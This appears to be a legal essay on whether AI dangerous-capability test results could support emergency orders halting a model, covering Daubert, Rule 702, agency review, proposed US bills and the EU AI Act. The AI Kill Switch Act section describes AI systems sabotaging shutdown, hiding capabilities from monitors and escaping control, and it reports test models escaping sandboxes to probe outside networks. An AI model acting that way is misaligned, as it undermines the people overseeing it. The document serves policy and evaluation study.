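# Dangerous capability evaluations as legal evidence of an AI emergency

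## Capability evaluations and the legal tests for expert evidence

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes and independent firms all run these tests, and developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. A government that wanted to stop a model would probably rely on the same results, and if the developer went to court, the law of evidence would control what the government's experts could tell the judge.

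Suppose Congress has passed one of the bills that would allow emergency orders against AI models. A testing team reports that it gave a model access to a simulated company network, with no human helping it, and that the model took control of the network in six of ten attempts. An official concludes that the model can attack networks unaided and issues an emergency order for the developer to halt it. The developer challenges the order in federal court. Its lawyers may well accept that the testers saw what they reported, but they will ask how closely the simulated network resembled a real one, whether the public can reach the version of the model that the team tested, and whether any of this amounts to the danger Congress had in mind.

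### How testers measure a capability

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into parts that a lawyer could examine one at a time: the task, the system under test, the inputs, the criteria for a good answer, the person or program that grades the answers, the metric, and the statistical analysis. The system under test includes the exact version, how the testers accessed it, its settings, its tools, and the computation or queries it was allowed. So "the model took the network in six of ten attempts" describes one version with one set of tools, as marked by one grader.

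Testers use four main kinds of evaluation. Automated tests give a model a fixed set of questions or short exercises, and software or another model grades the answers. They are easy to repeat and produce a percentage. Long agent tasks give the model a goal and a computer and let it plan its own steps, sometimes for hours. The official's network test is one of these. Some testers convert such results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In red-teaming, specialists attack the model by trying different inputs to find ones that draw out behavior the developer meant to prevent. Red teams often deliver a demonstration but no score.

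Uplift trials compare people who do a task with AI help and people who do it without. Carro and colleagues exclude these trials from their definition of a capability evaluation because the trials measure the effect of AI help on human subjects. Developers and governments still treat them as evidence of dangerous capability, since a novice with a chatbot is one of their main worries.

A score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. Much of that work goes into the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. On a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities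 of one common type. Researchers on the Naptime project then built a better harness, and the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when they allowed it several. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a model's score below what it could achieve with more effort or better tools.

Safeguards are measures that stop users from reaching a capability the model has. They include refusals, which developers train into the model, and classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. Testers sometimes work with a version that has no safeguards to learn what the model could do for somebody who got around them. Their result may then describe a system that the public cannot use.

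### From *Frye* to *Daubert*

American courts let ordinary witnesses describe what they saw. Experts may also give opinions, subject to conditions that courts have imposed for about a century. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit the results of an early lie detector because the technique was not generally accepted in its field. Most courts adopted this test, and some state courts, including New York's, still apply it. An official who sued in such a state would have to show that specialists accept the testing method. The parties would probably fight over whether the relevant specialists are the fairly small group of people who evaluate AI models or computer security researchers and statisticians at large.

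Federal courts dropped *Frye* after the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), which made the trial judge a gatekeeper who must decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for the court to hear. The test is now in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the current text (*Rule 702*, 2023), the witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the witness must also show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

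*Daubert* also gave judges five factors for assessing reliability, and the network test does unevenly on them.

- **Testability.** Can anyone check the method? Another team could run the same model on the same practice network, provided that the developer still offers that version and the testers hand over the network.
- **Peer review and publication.** Many results appear only in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and risks, and no journal referee has seen them.
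- **Known or potential error rate.** Six in ten is the model's success rate. The error rate of the test is how often it would mark a harmless model as dangerous or clear a dangerous one, and to learn that, testers need some independent way of knowing which models are dangerous. They cannot lawfully let a model loose on real companies to find out.
- **Standards and controls.** The judge would look for a written protocol that fixed the number of attempts, the tools and the grading before the test began.
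- **General acceptance.** The old *Frye* test survives as one factor among five. Barnett and Thiergart, who are skeptical about much of what people claim for evaluations, accept that a completed task "conclusively establishes" that the model has the ability to do it. They do not accept that a failed task shows the ability is missing.

That last asymmetry helps the government because the official is relying on a success, but secrecy weakens its case. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) describes two problems that AI forensic tools have with the same factors: courts often do not know the quality of the private data on which vendors tested a tool, and trade secrets restrict peer review. Evaluators also keep many of their test questions private, though for a better reason, since a published question can end up in the next model's training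 data.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) has already carried out an exercise of this kind for watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written. It turned the *Daubert* factors and a federal forensic standard into a 60-point scale with three mandatory gates, and then tested whether the watermarks survived attack. Paraphrasing a text while keeping its meaning removed the mark every time for two of the three methods tested and 98.3% of the time for the other. A similar scorecard for network tests would have to record how much the result changes when someone rewords the instructions or swaps the harness, and the Naptime figures suggest that the change can be large.

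The advisory committee that drafts the rule adds other factors from later cases to these five in its notes, and two of the additions matter here. Judges ask whether an expert's opinion came from research done independently of the lawsuit, which favors a test that a developer or institute ran as part of its normal work before anyone considered an order. They also ask whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations. For the network test, those would include that the model had seen a solution in training, or that the grader had counted a partial break-in as a full one.

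### *Kumho Tire* and the 2023 amendment

An AI evaluator cannot avoid *Daubert* by arguing that her work is closer to engineering than to science, because the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999). A tire on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out in July 1993 and a passenger died. The plaintiffs' expert, Dennis Carlson, examined the tire by eye and by touch. He reasoned that a tire damaged by underinflation or overloading should show at least two of four physical signs, and that if he found fewer than two, and no other, less common cause, he could blame a defect. The tire was bald in places, had at least two badly repaired punctures, and showed several of the four signs to a limited degree, but he judged them insignificant.

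The trial judge excluded his testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. It held that judges' gatekeeping duty covers technical and other specialized knowledge as well as science, and that judges may use whichever *Daubert* factors fit the case. Appeal courts may overturn the trial judge only for an abuse of discretion, so they could uphold different rulings by two judges on the same evaluation.

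The most important part of the decision for AI testing is its narrow focus. The Court asked whether Carlson could reliably determine why this particular tire had failed, not whether looking at and feeling tires is a sound method in general. By the same reasoning, a judge would rule on whether an AI testing team could reliably reach the specific conclusion it wanted to present. A team might be very good at measuring how models perform on practice networks and still have no reliable way of telling whether this model could take over a hospital's network.

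Rule 702 became stricter, or at least clearer, in December 2023. Many judges had been admitting experts whose opinions had a thin factual basis, reasoning that the jury could take that into account. The advisory committee called this an incorrect application of the rule. The amended text requires the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets each condition, and the judge must decide whether it does before the jury hears the testimony. The committee also reworded the final condition to require that an expert's opinion stay within what the method can support. It warned forensic experts against claiming complete certainty when a method is subjective, and advised judges to get an estimate of the error rate where they can. An expert could fairly safely testify that a model took over a particular network in six of ten attempts, but would need much more evidence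 to testify that the model can bring down a bank.

Even so, exclusion is not the normal outcome. In its notes to an earlier amendment, in 2000, the committee observed that judges rarely reject expert testimony. It also repeated the Supreme Court's view that cross-examination and contrary evidence are the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence".

### Admissibility, weight and standards of proof

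Admissibility is whether a court may consider evidence, and weight is how much that evidence proves once admitted. The committee distinguishes the two by quoting an appeals court, which described the reliability requirement as "lower than the merits standard of correctness". A judge can therefore admit the network test, hear an opposing expert whom she also finds reliable, and believe that expert instead.

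The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be at the end of the case. In most civil cases, a claim must be more likely true than not. Some civil matters require clear and convincing evidence, and criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts reviewing a government agency's findings often require only substantial evidence, the amount a reasonable mind would accept as adequate, so they may uphold a finding they would not have made themselves.

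A test result multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by the chance that a dangerous model would produce that result, divided by the chance that a harmless one would. Suppose a dangerous model would pass the network test 90% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time, because the practice network has holes that real networks lack. A pass then triples the odds. Two judges could both readily admit this evidence and still reach different conclusions. A judge who began at even odds would end at three to one, or 75%, which is enough for an ordinary civil case. A judge who began at one chance in ten would end at 25%, which is not enough.

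Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the largest factor by which a single result can move belief under a fixed testing budget, and calls it the evidential ceiling. In this analysis, a test's value depends on how well it separates the two hypotheses, which the attack success rate alone does not determine. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. An emergency order would usually concern rare harms, but the shortfall is mainly a problem for someone trying to prove a model safe, whereas the official is trying to prove it dangerous.

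### The four steps to an emergency finding

An emergency finding is an official determination that the facts satisfy a legal condition for emergency action against an AI model. To base this finding on a test report, an official has to establish four claims in order.

1. The model got this result.
2. The result shows a capability.
3. The capability creates a risk, given the safeguards on the model and who has access to it.
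4. The risk meets the legal threshold.

Step 1 depends on records. The testers can produce logs, identify the version they tested and explain the grading, and a dispute at this stage would be about whether they made mistakes.

Step 2 is harder because a test is a sample. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably score about the same on further questions from that set, but real attackers do not draw their targets from a standard set. The model might do worse against a defended network, or better if the practice network was too limited to allow an approach that would work on a real one.

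Step 3 involves facts that the testing team may not have. For example, the developer's classifiers may block nearly all such requests, or only a few vetted customers may be able to use the model. The official might reply that these safeguards wouldn't protect anyone if a thief copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Evidence on these points would come from security specialists and the developer's staff.

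Step 4 depends on the words of the statute and is partly a question of law, on which an evaluator has no special authority. It is also where a judge would be most likely to find what the Supreme Court in *General Electric v. Joiner* called "too great an analytical gap" between data and opinion, because it moves from results on a practice network to the conclusion that a legal emergency exists.

Doubts accumulate at each step from an evaluation result to a finding of risk. Someone who is 90% sure of the result, 80% sure that it shows a capability if the result is right, and 70% sure that the capability creates a risk if it exists should be only about 50% sure of all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504), even before considering the legal threshold. Judges rarely multiply probabilities like this, but a developer's lawyer can make the same point in words.

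### Rulings so far

As of early October 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the results of a dangerous capability evaluation satisfy Rule 702. Related precedent is also scarce. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the scientific evidence manual written for federal judges, describes the case law on AI as limited and adds that even when it grows, judges will still have to examine each system on its own facts.

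The closest ruling came in Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman and OpenAI over the company's move away from its charitable origins. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided what Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, could tell the jury. The judge allowed his opinions that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries substantial risks without further work on understanding and control, and that companies have strong incentives to proceed despite those risks. She excluded his opinion that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic. OpenAI had objected that he cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction without analyzing them, and Musk's side conceded that Russell did not adopt them as his own. The judge held that an expert may not simply repeat what others have said out of court, and that to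 the extent the opinion relied on those estimates, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

Russell had run no tests on any model, so the order does not address the first three steps. It is also one trial judge's ruling in a case about corporate promises, and according to ABC News the same judge warned the lawyers at trial not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers. Still, it gives some idea of which witnesses would have trouble. A tester who describes her own experiment is in a much better position than Russell was on his fourth opinion. An official's expert who recites a risk rating from a developer's system card, without having checked the work behind it, is in roughly the position Russell was in. Even admitted testimony may not address the point at issue. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* noted that his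 account of general risks did not by itself show that OpenAI had broken a specific commitment.

Courts have ruled more often on evidence produced by an AI system than on evidence of what an AI system can do. *AI Takes the Stand* describes mixed results. Some judges excluded AI-produced evidence when the expert had not verified the output or could not explain the method, while others admitted it on a proper foundation. According to *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a proposed Rule 707 would hold machine output to a similar standard when no expert presents it.

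Copyright litigation may produce a closer precedent. Authors suing AI companies want to prove that a model has memorized their books, which requires testing it. In July 2026 the defendants in the Mosaic copyright case attacked a witness who had asked ChatGPT the question and, they argued, parroted its answers, according to Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026). In August, in what looks like the same dispute, a proposed class of authors told a federal judge in California that their expert "easily passes" the bar for expert testimony and that using a language model as a testing tool is no reason to exclude him, according to a second Mealey's report, *Authors* (2026). Automated evaluations of dangerous capabilities often use one model to grade another, so a ruling on that motion would bear directly on them.

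## Which evidence rules would apply to an emergency order

Rule 702 and *Daubert* bind federal judges, but federal agencies follow other rules, so the legal tests a capability evaluation must pass depend on who decides to halt the model. An agency could issue the order itself and defend it in court afterwards. Congress could instead require a judge to issue it at the government's request. Or the executive branch could act on national-security grounds, where judges usually defer to it and some of the evidence may be secret.

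### When an agency issues the order

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which governs federal agencies, is very permissive about evidence. Under section 556(d) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an agency holding a formal hearing may receive "any oral or documentary evidence" and should exclude only what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. Hearsay is allowed, and an expert can testify without first showing that her method is reliable. The party that wants the order has the burden of proof. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the agency must find the facts more likely true than not.

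These provisions apply only where Congress has told an agency to decide "on the record" after a hearing. Elsewhere the APA contains almost no rules on evidence, and an official may decide from a file of documents.

In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court held that written medical reports could amount to substantial evidence even though the doctors who wrote them did not attend the hearing. Perales had claimed disability benefits for a back injury, and his own doctor testified for him. The government relied on reports from doctors who had examined him and on a medical adviser who had not. Perales's lawyer objected that the reports were hearsay and that he could not cross-examine the doctors who wrote them. The Court noted that those doctors had no stake in the result, that their findings were consistent, and that Perales could have subpoenaed them but had not.

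A government institute's report on the network test closely resembles those doctors' reports, and an official could probably put it in the file without calling the testers as witnesses. But the Court relied on medical examinations being routine and standardized, and tests on AI agents are not. An official could more easily use a developer's own system card, since the company would have trouble arguing that its own published results are unreliable.

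A developer that lost before the agency could go to court, where the judge would normally decide whether the agency's decision was defensible on its existing record, without hearing the experts again. After a formal hearing, she would ask whether substantial evidence supported the decision. After an informal decision, she would ask whether the agency was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained that second test in 1983 in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, where it faulted a safety agency for canceling a rule on airbags and automatic seatbelts. An agency must examine the relevant data, explain how the data led to its decision, and not ignore an important part of the problem. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many agency cases, held that the two tests require the same amount of factual support.

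Judges defer even more when an agency is making predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear waste would release nothing harmful once in permanent storage, although no permanent storage site existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent, reasoning that the Commission was making predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

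Government lawyers would surely cite that case to defend a halt, because the claim that a model is about to cause mass harm is a prediction with almost no track record. But the Commission had worked on its rule for years, had openly discussed the uncertainties, and had erred on the side of caution elsewhere in the same set of estimates. An official who halts a model within a week of reading a test report will have less evidence and analysis on record. To earn the same deference, she should at least write down the obvious doubts about the practice network and explain why she acted anyway.

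### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would give an agency the power to halt a model. Under Section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could use a four-stage process to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill ties to mass casualties or very large property losses.

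1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary determines that the danger is too imminent. The Secretary does not need a technical assessment at this stage.
2. The developer has ten days to apply for an expedited hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A decision is due within 30 days of the application.
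3. For a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives its factual basis and principal reasons. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, it must include a technical assessment that applies them.
4. The developer may then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which may interfere with the final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

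The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the second stage as a hearing at which the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order". The weight of that burden depends on the phrase "adequate evidence", which the drafters did not define. Government procurement rules, which let agencies suspend a contractor on "adequate evidence" of misconduct, define the phrase as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that the misconduct occurred. A longer ban generally requires proof that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), which involved a contractor suspended by the Navy, the D.C. Circuit compared adequate evidence to the probable cause police need for an arrest.

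If judges borrowed that meaning, the Secretary could win with evidence that would lose an ordinary civil case. Someone who put the chance that a model was dangerous at 10% before seeing the network test, and at 25% afterward, would not find the danger more likely than not, but might still think it reasonable to believe in it. A developer's lawyers would answer that the hearing falls under the APA's formal rules, so *Steadman* requires stronger evidence. That argument is shaky because the bill calls for a "hearing" without the usual words "on the record". The lawyers might do better arguing that "adequate" repeats a word from the standard definition of substantial evidence, though that test is not demanding either.

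The hearing also comes early, because it concerns the provisional order, for which the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The bill provides no second hearing before the final order, so the developer should challenge the test report at this one. Section 8 gives the developer no express right to subpoena the testers, which weakens the comparison with Perales, who could have called his doctors as witnesses but chose not to.

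The clause on published methods might matter more to evaluators than the burden of proof. Suppose the Department of Commerce publishes a protocol requiring 20 attempts, a defended network and two independent graders. A technical assessment based on ten attempts against an undefended network would fail by the department's own standards, and a judge could see that without being an expert. The protocol would serve much the same purpose as *Daubert*'s factor on standards and controls does in court. But the clause applies only "if" the Secretary has published such methods, and section 8 does not require anyone to write them, so a Secretary could avoid the constraint by not publishing any.

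The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary must consult but may overrule. The deference in *Baltimore Gas* rested on the agency's expertise. If the Under Secretary's staff doubted the test and the Secretary halted the model anyway, the developer could argue against deference because the decision didn't come from the experts.

Until there is a final order, though, courts may review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Suing over the final order does not pause it. Judges ordinarily grant a pause when the challenger is likely to win and meets other conditions, but the *FRONTIER Act* would let the district court suspend an order only after ruling that it is unlawful. A developer with good arguments about the network test could therefore spend weeks with its model switched off before any judge considered them.

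### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would also let an agency act first, but a test score could not trigger the process. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from a monitoring mechanism, escaping control, or causing deaths or economic damage on a large scale. To count, an incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The model that took over six of ten practice networks would therefore not have caused a covered incident.

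The boundary of structured testing is less clear when a test goes wrong. Business Today reports that developers have disclosed cases of test models escaping their sandboxes, the sealed environments where tests are meant to stay, and probing outside networks. The government would argue that this happened outside structured testing, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment and a model attacking someone else's server has left it. The developer would reply that the test was still running and fell under "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. I expect most judges would favor the government, given the bill's purpose, but the drafters could settle the question by adding a sentence.

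Evaluations could still support an order after an incident. To prove that a system hid a capability, the government has to prove that the system has it, and testing is the natural way to do that. Investigators could also recreate the events in a laboratory to learn whether the model or a human operator caused the damage.

The bill provides much less procedure than the FRONTIER Act. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill contains no standard of proof, no duty to show the company the evidence, and no standard of judicial review, so the APA's general tests would presumably apply.

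### Whether *Daubert* matters if agencies are exempt

As a matter of procedure, *Daubert* does not govern an agency's emergency order. Agencies need not follow Rule 702, and a judge who reviews their decisions reads a written record instead of listening to experts. An evaluator whose report led to an order under either bill might therefore never face a *Daubert* motion.

The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, has nonetheless applied the substance of *Daubert* to agency cases. *Donahue v. Barnhart* (2002) concerned an expert who had told a Social Security hearing what jobs a disabled man could do. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that Rule 702 did not apply, but reasoned that an agency's decision needs substantial evidence, and evidence is not substantial "if vital testimony has been conjured out of whole cloth". The claimant still lost because nobody had challenged the basis of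 the expert's opinion at the hearing. In asylum cases including *Niam v. Ashcroft* (2004) and *Pasha v. Gonzales* (2005), the Seventh Circuit held that the "spirit of *Daubert*" applies to administrative proceedings. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court limited what claimants can demand from experts who keep their data private.

These decisions do not bind the judges in Washington who would hear the developer's challenge under both bills. The D.C. Circuit has taken a similar approach without mentioning *Daubert*. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the Environmental Protection Agency had used a general computer model of how pollutants spread through the air to classify an industrial chemical as high-risk. The industry objected that the chemical did not behave as the model assumed. The court set the classification aside because the agency had shown no rational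 relationship between its model and the chemical's known behavior. This is almost the same question as in *Kumho Tire*, and a developer could raise it against the network test by asking why results from a practice network with no monitoring staff should be a guide to real hospitals, which do have such staff.

A court reviewing the order would still consider whether the expert evidence is reliable, but the agency can satisfy the court more easily than it could at trial. A trial judge applying Rule 702 asks whether the government has shown that its expert is reliable, while a judge reviewing an agency asks whether a reasonable official could have relied on her. The Supreme Court held in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) that when qualified experts disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own. A developer therefore would not win just by producing three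 professors who distrust the network test. It has a better chance if it can show that the official never addressed their main criticism.

### When a judge must order the halt

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that would require the government to persuade a judge before suspending a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Department of Commerce could ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model that poses an imminent risk on the scale of mass casualties or very large losses. No other department, agency or officer could suspend one. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as an early, private draft. Neither account mentions a standard of proof, so the usual rules for civil lawsuits are the best guide.

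In an emergency, Commerce would ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until the trial ends, or for a temporary restraining order to cover the days before the judge can hold a hearing. Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a party seeking a preliminary injunction must ordinarily show that it is likely to win at trial, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an injunction.

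Judges relax the evidence rules at this stage because there is so little time. The leading case is *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), in which a deaf graduate student had obtained a preliminary injunction making his university pay for a sign-language interpreter. He had graduated by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, which held that the injunction had not settled who should ultimately pay. Judges customarily grant preliminary injunctions after less formal procedures and on less complete evidence than a trial requires, so their early findings do not bind the court later.

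Lower courts have taken this as permission to accept written statements and hearsay at injunction hearings. Many also treat a *Daubert* objection at this stage as a reason to give expert testimony less weight rather than exclude it. An official could probably present the network test through a written declaration from the lead tester, with the logs attached. The developer would file declarations in reply, and the judge might decide within days, perhaps without hearing either expert in person.

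Rule 702 would apply in full at the trial, where Commerce would seek a permanent injunction. The judge would still screen experts less strictly than *Daubert* suggests, because injunction cases have no jury and appeals courts worry less about screening when the judge also decides the facts. She could hear the tester and give no weight to the conclusion about a hospital if she found that a test on a practice network didn't support it. The trial might come too late to matter if the developer has replaced the model by then.

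Supporters of court orders are more concerned about political abuse than about evidence rules. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that the government should have to prove its case to a judge because an administration could otherwise use safety as a pretext to punish a company whose models produce content it dislikes. Cato would require judicial approval even for imminent risks, but through a faster process. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today.

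Anthropic has made some concessions to critics of its draft bill. In a response reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that Anthropic wants Commerce to be able to seek a court order against a model that is both dangerously capable and poorly safeguarded, using an outside evaluator's findings to support the request. On October 20, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft.

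If Cimino's description became law, Commerce would need evidence about safeguards as well as capability, and the network test covers only capability. But courts apply evidence rules loosely at injunction hearings, so admissibility would seldom decide the case. The two approaches differ mostly in timing and deference. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stops while the parties argue, and the judge eventually decides whether the Secretary was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the model keeps running until a judge is herself persuaded. Waiting for the judge is a serious drawback if a dangerous model can do its damage in two days, but it is worthwhile if officials tend to misread tests.

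### National-security orders

The executive branch has already acted against AI models without a statute written for that purpose. CNA reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. A future administration might again prefer national-security powers, partly because judges are reluctant to second-guess their use.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the strongest recent precedent for that reluctance. Congress had banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, reasoning that China could use the app to collect Americans' data. TikTok objected that this danger was speculative, but the Supreme Court upheld the law. The Court gave the government's informed judgment "substantial respect" and accepted that national security officials often have to make predictions from incomplete evidence. It based its decision on the public record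 and did not use the classified material the government had filed.

Courts should defer less to an emergency order against an American developer than they did in the TikTok case. Congress made the judgment about TikTok after the executive branch had studied the company for years, and the threat came from a foreign adversary. An order based on one official's reading of one test report would have much less support. Deference has limits even in this field. A court struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a September briefing, Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

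Under *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the developer would get to see the unclassified evidence behind the order. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used for training. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects after receiving advice from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of officials that reviews foreign purchases. The D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. It said the government should first have told the company what it intended to do, shown it the unclassified evidence, and given it a chance to respond.

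Limiting disclosure to "unclassified" material could exclude most of the important evidence from a capability test. Government testers who measure whether a model can help with weapons may use classified questions. The developer might then learn that its model passed without seeing the questions, and its experts could not check the grading or search the training data for the same material. The FRONTIER Act would require more disclosure, because the Secretary would have to make available "all information" behind the order, with no exception for secrets. An administration would probably argue that Congress could not have meant to require disclosure of classified files.

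The bill would also largely close this route. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute would authorize such an order unless it expressly referred to section 8. An administration could still try to act on a different ground, such as a foreign government's theft of the model. The court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason.

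### After the November 2026 elections

None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee on July 23. Pending bills die when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which will be friendlier. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate.

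The text may change before then. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. The changes they list concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors, and do not affect section 8's burden of proof. Lieu also plans to push for his bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). President Trump remains the main obstacle. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes him as bristling at anything that could hinder the industry, and Democrats alone are well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto.

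### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets out a procedure for acting on test results. Articles 90 to 93 contain this procedure and cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce the rules for these models from August 2026.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. Reason to suspect is a low standard, and the network test would probably meet it if the panel thought the result was sound. An alert allows the Commission to use its other powers to investigate, but does not itself restrict the model.

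Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer, including records of its own testing. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. They may request access through the developer's programming interface or to the source code. This is an advantage over the American bills because the decision-maker can follow up a doubtful result from another laboratory with a second test that it designs and has the access to run properly.

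Under Article 93, the Commission may request measures to reduce the risk where its evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where that is "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the explicit evidence requirement applies to the milder remedy. A developer could argue that the Commission needs at least as much evidence to request a withdrawal as to request better safeguards. A developer that refuses a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

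EU judges have no equivalent of Rule 702, and they give the Commission considerable discretion on complex technical questions. But in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a dispute over the predicted effects of a merger between packaging companies, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusions drawn from it. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists had not proved the danger to humans. It added that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Six successful takeovers of a practice network are evidence of more than a hypothetical risk. A developer fighting a recall would probably concede this but dispute whether the takeovers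 can support a conclusion about real networks.

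## Scores from automated tests: repeatability and error rates

If a model takes over a practice network in six of ten attempts, its developer will ask how much anyone can conclude from that result, whether the dispute reaches an American judge, an agency or the European Commission. Real testing has produced similar results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model had done so in 6 of 10.

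### How testers produce a score

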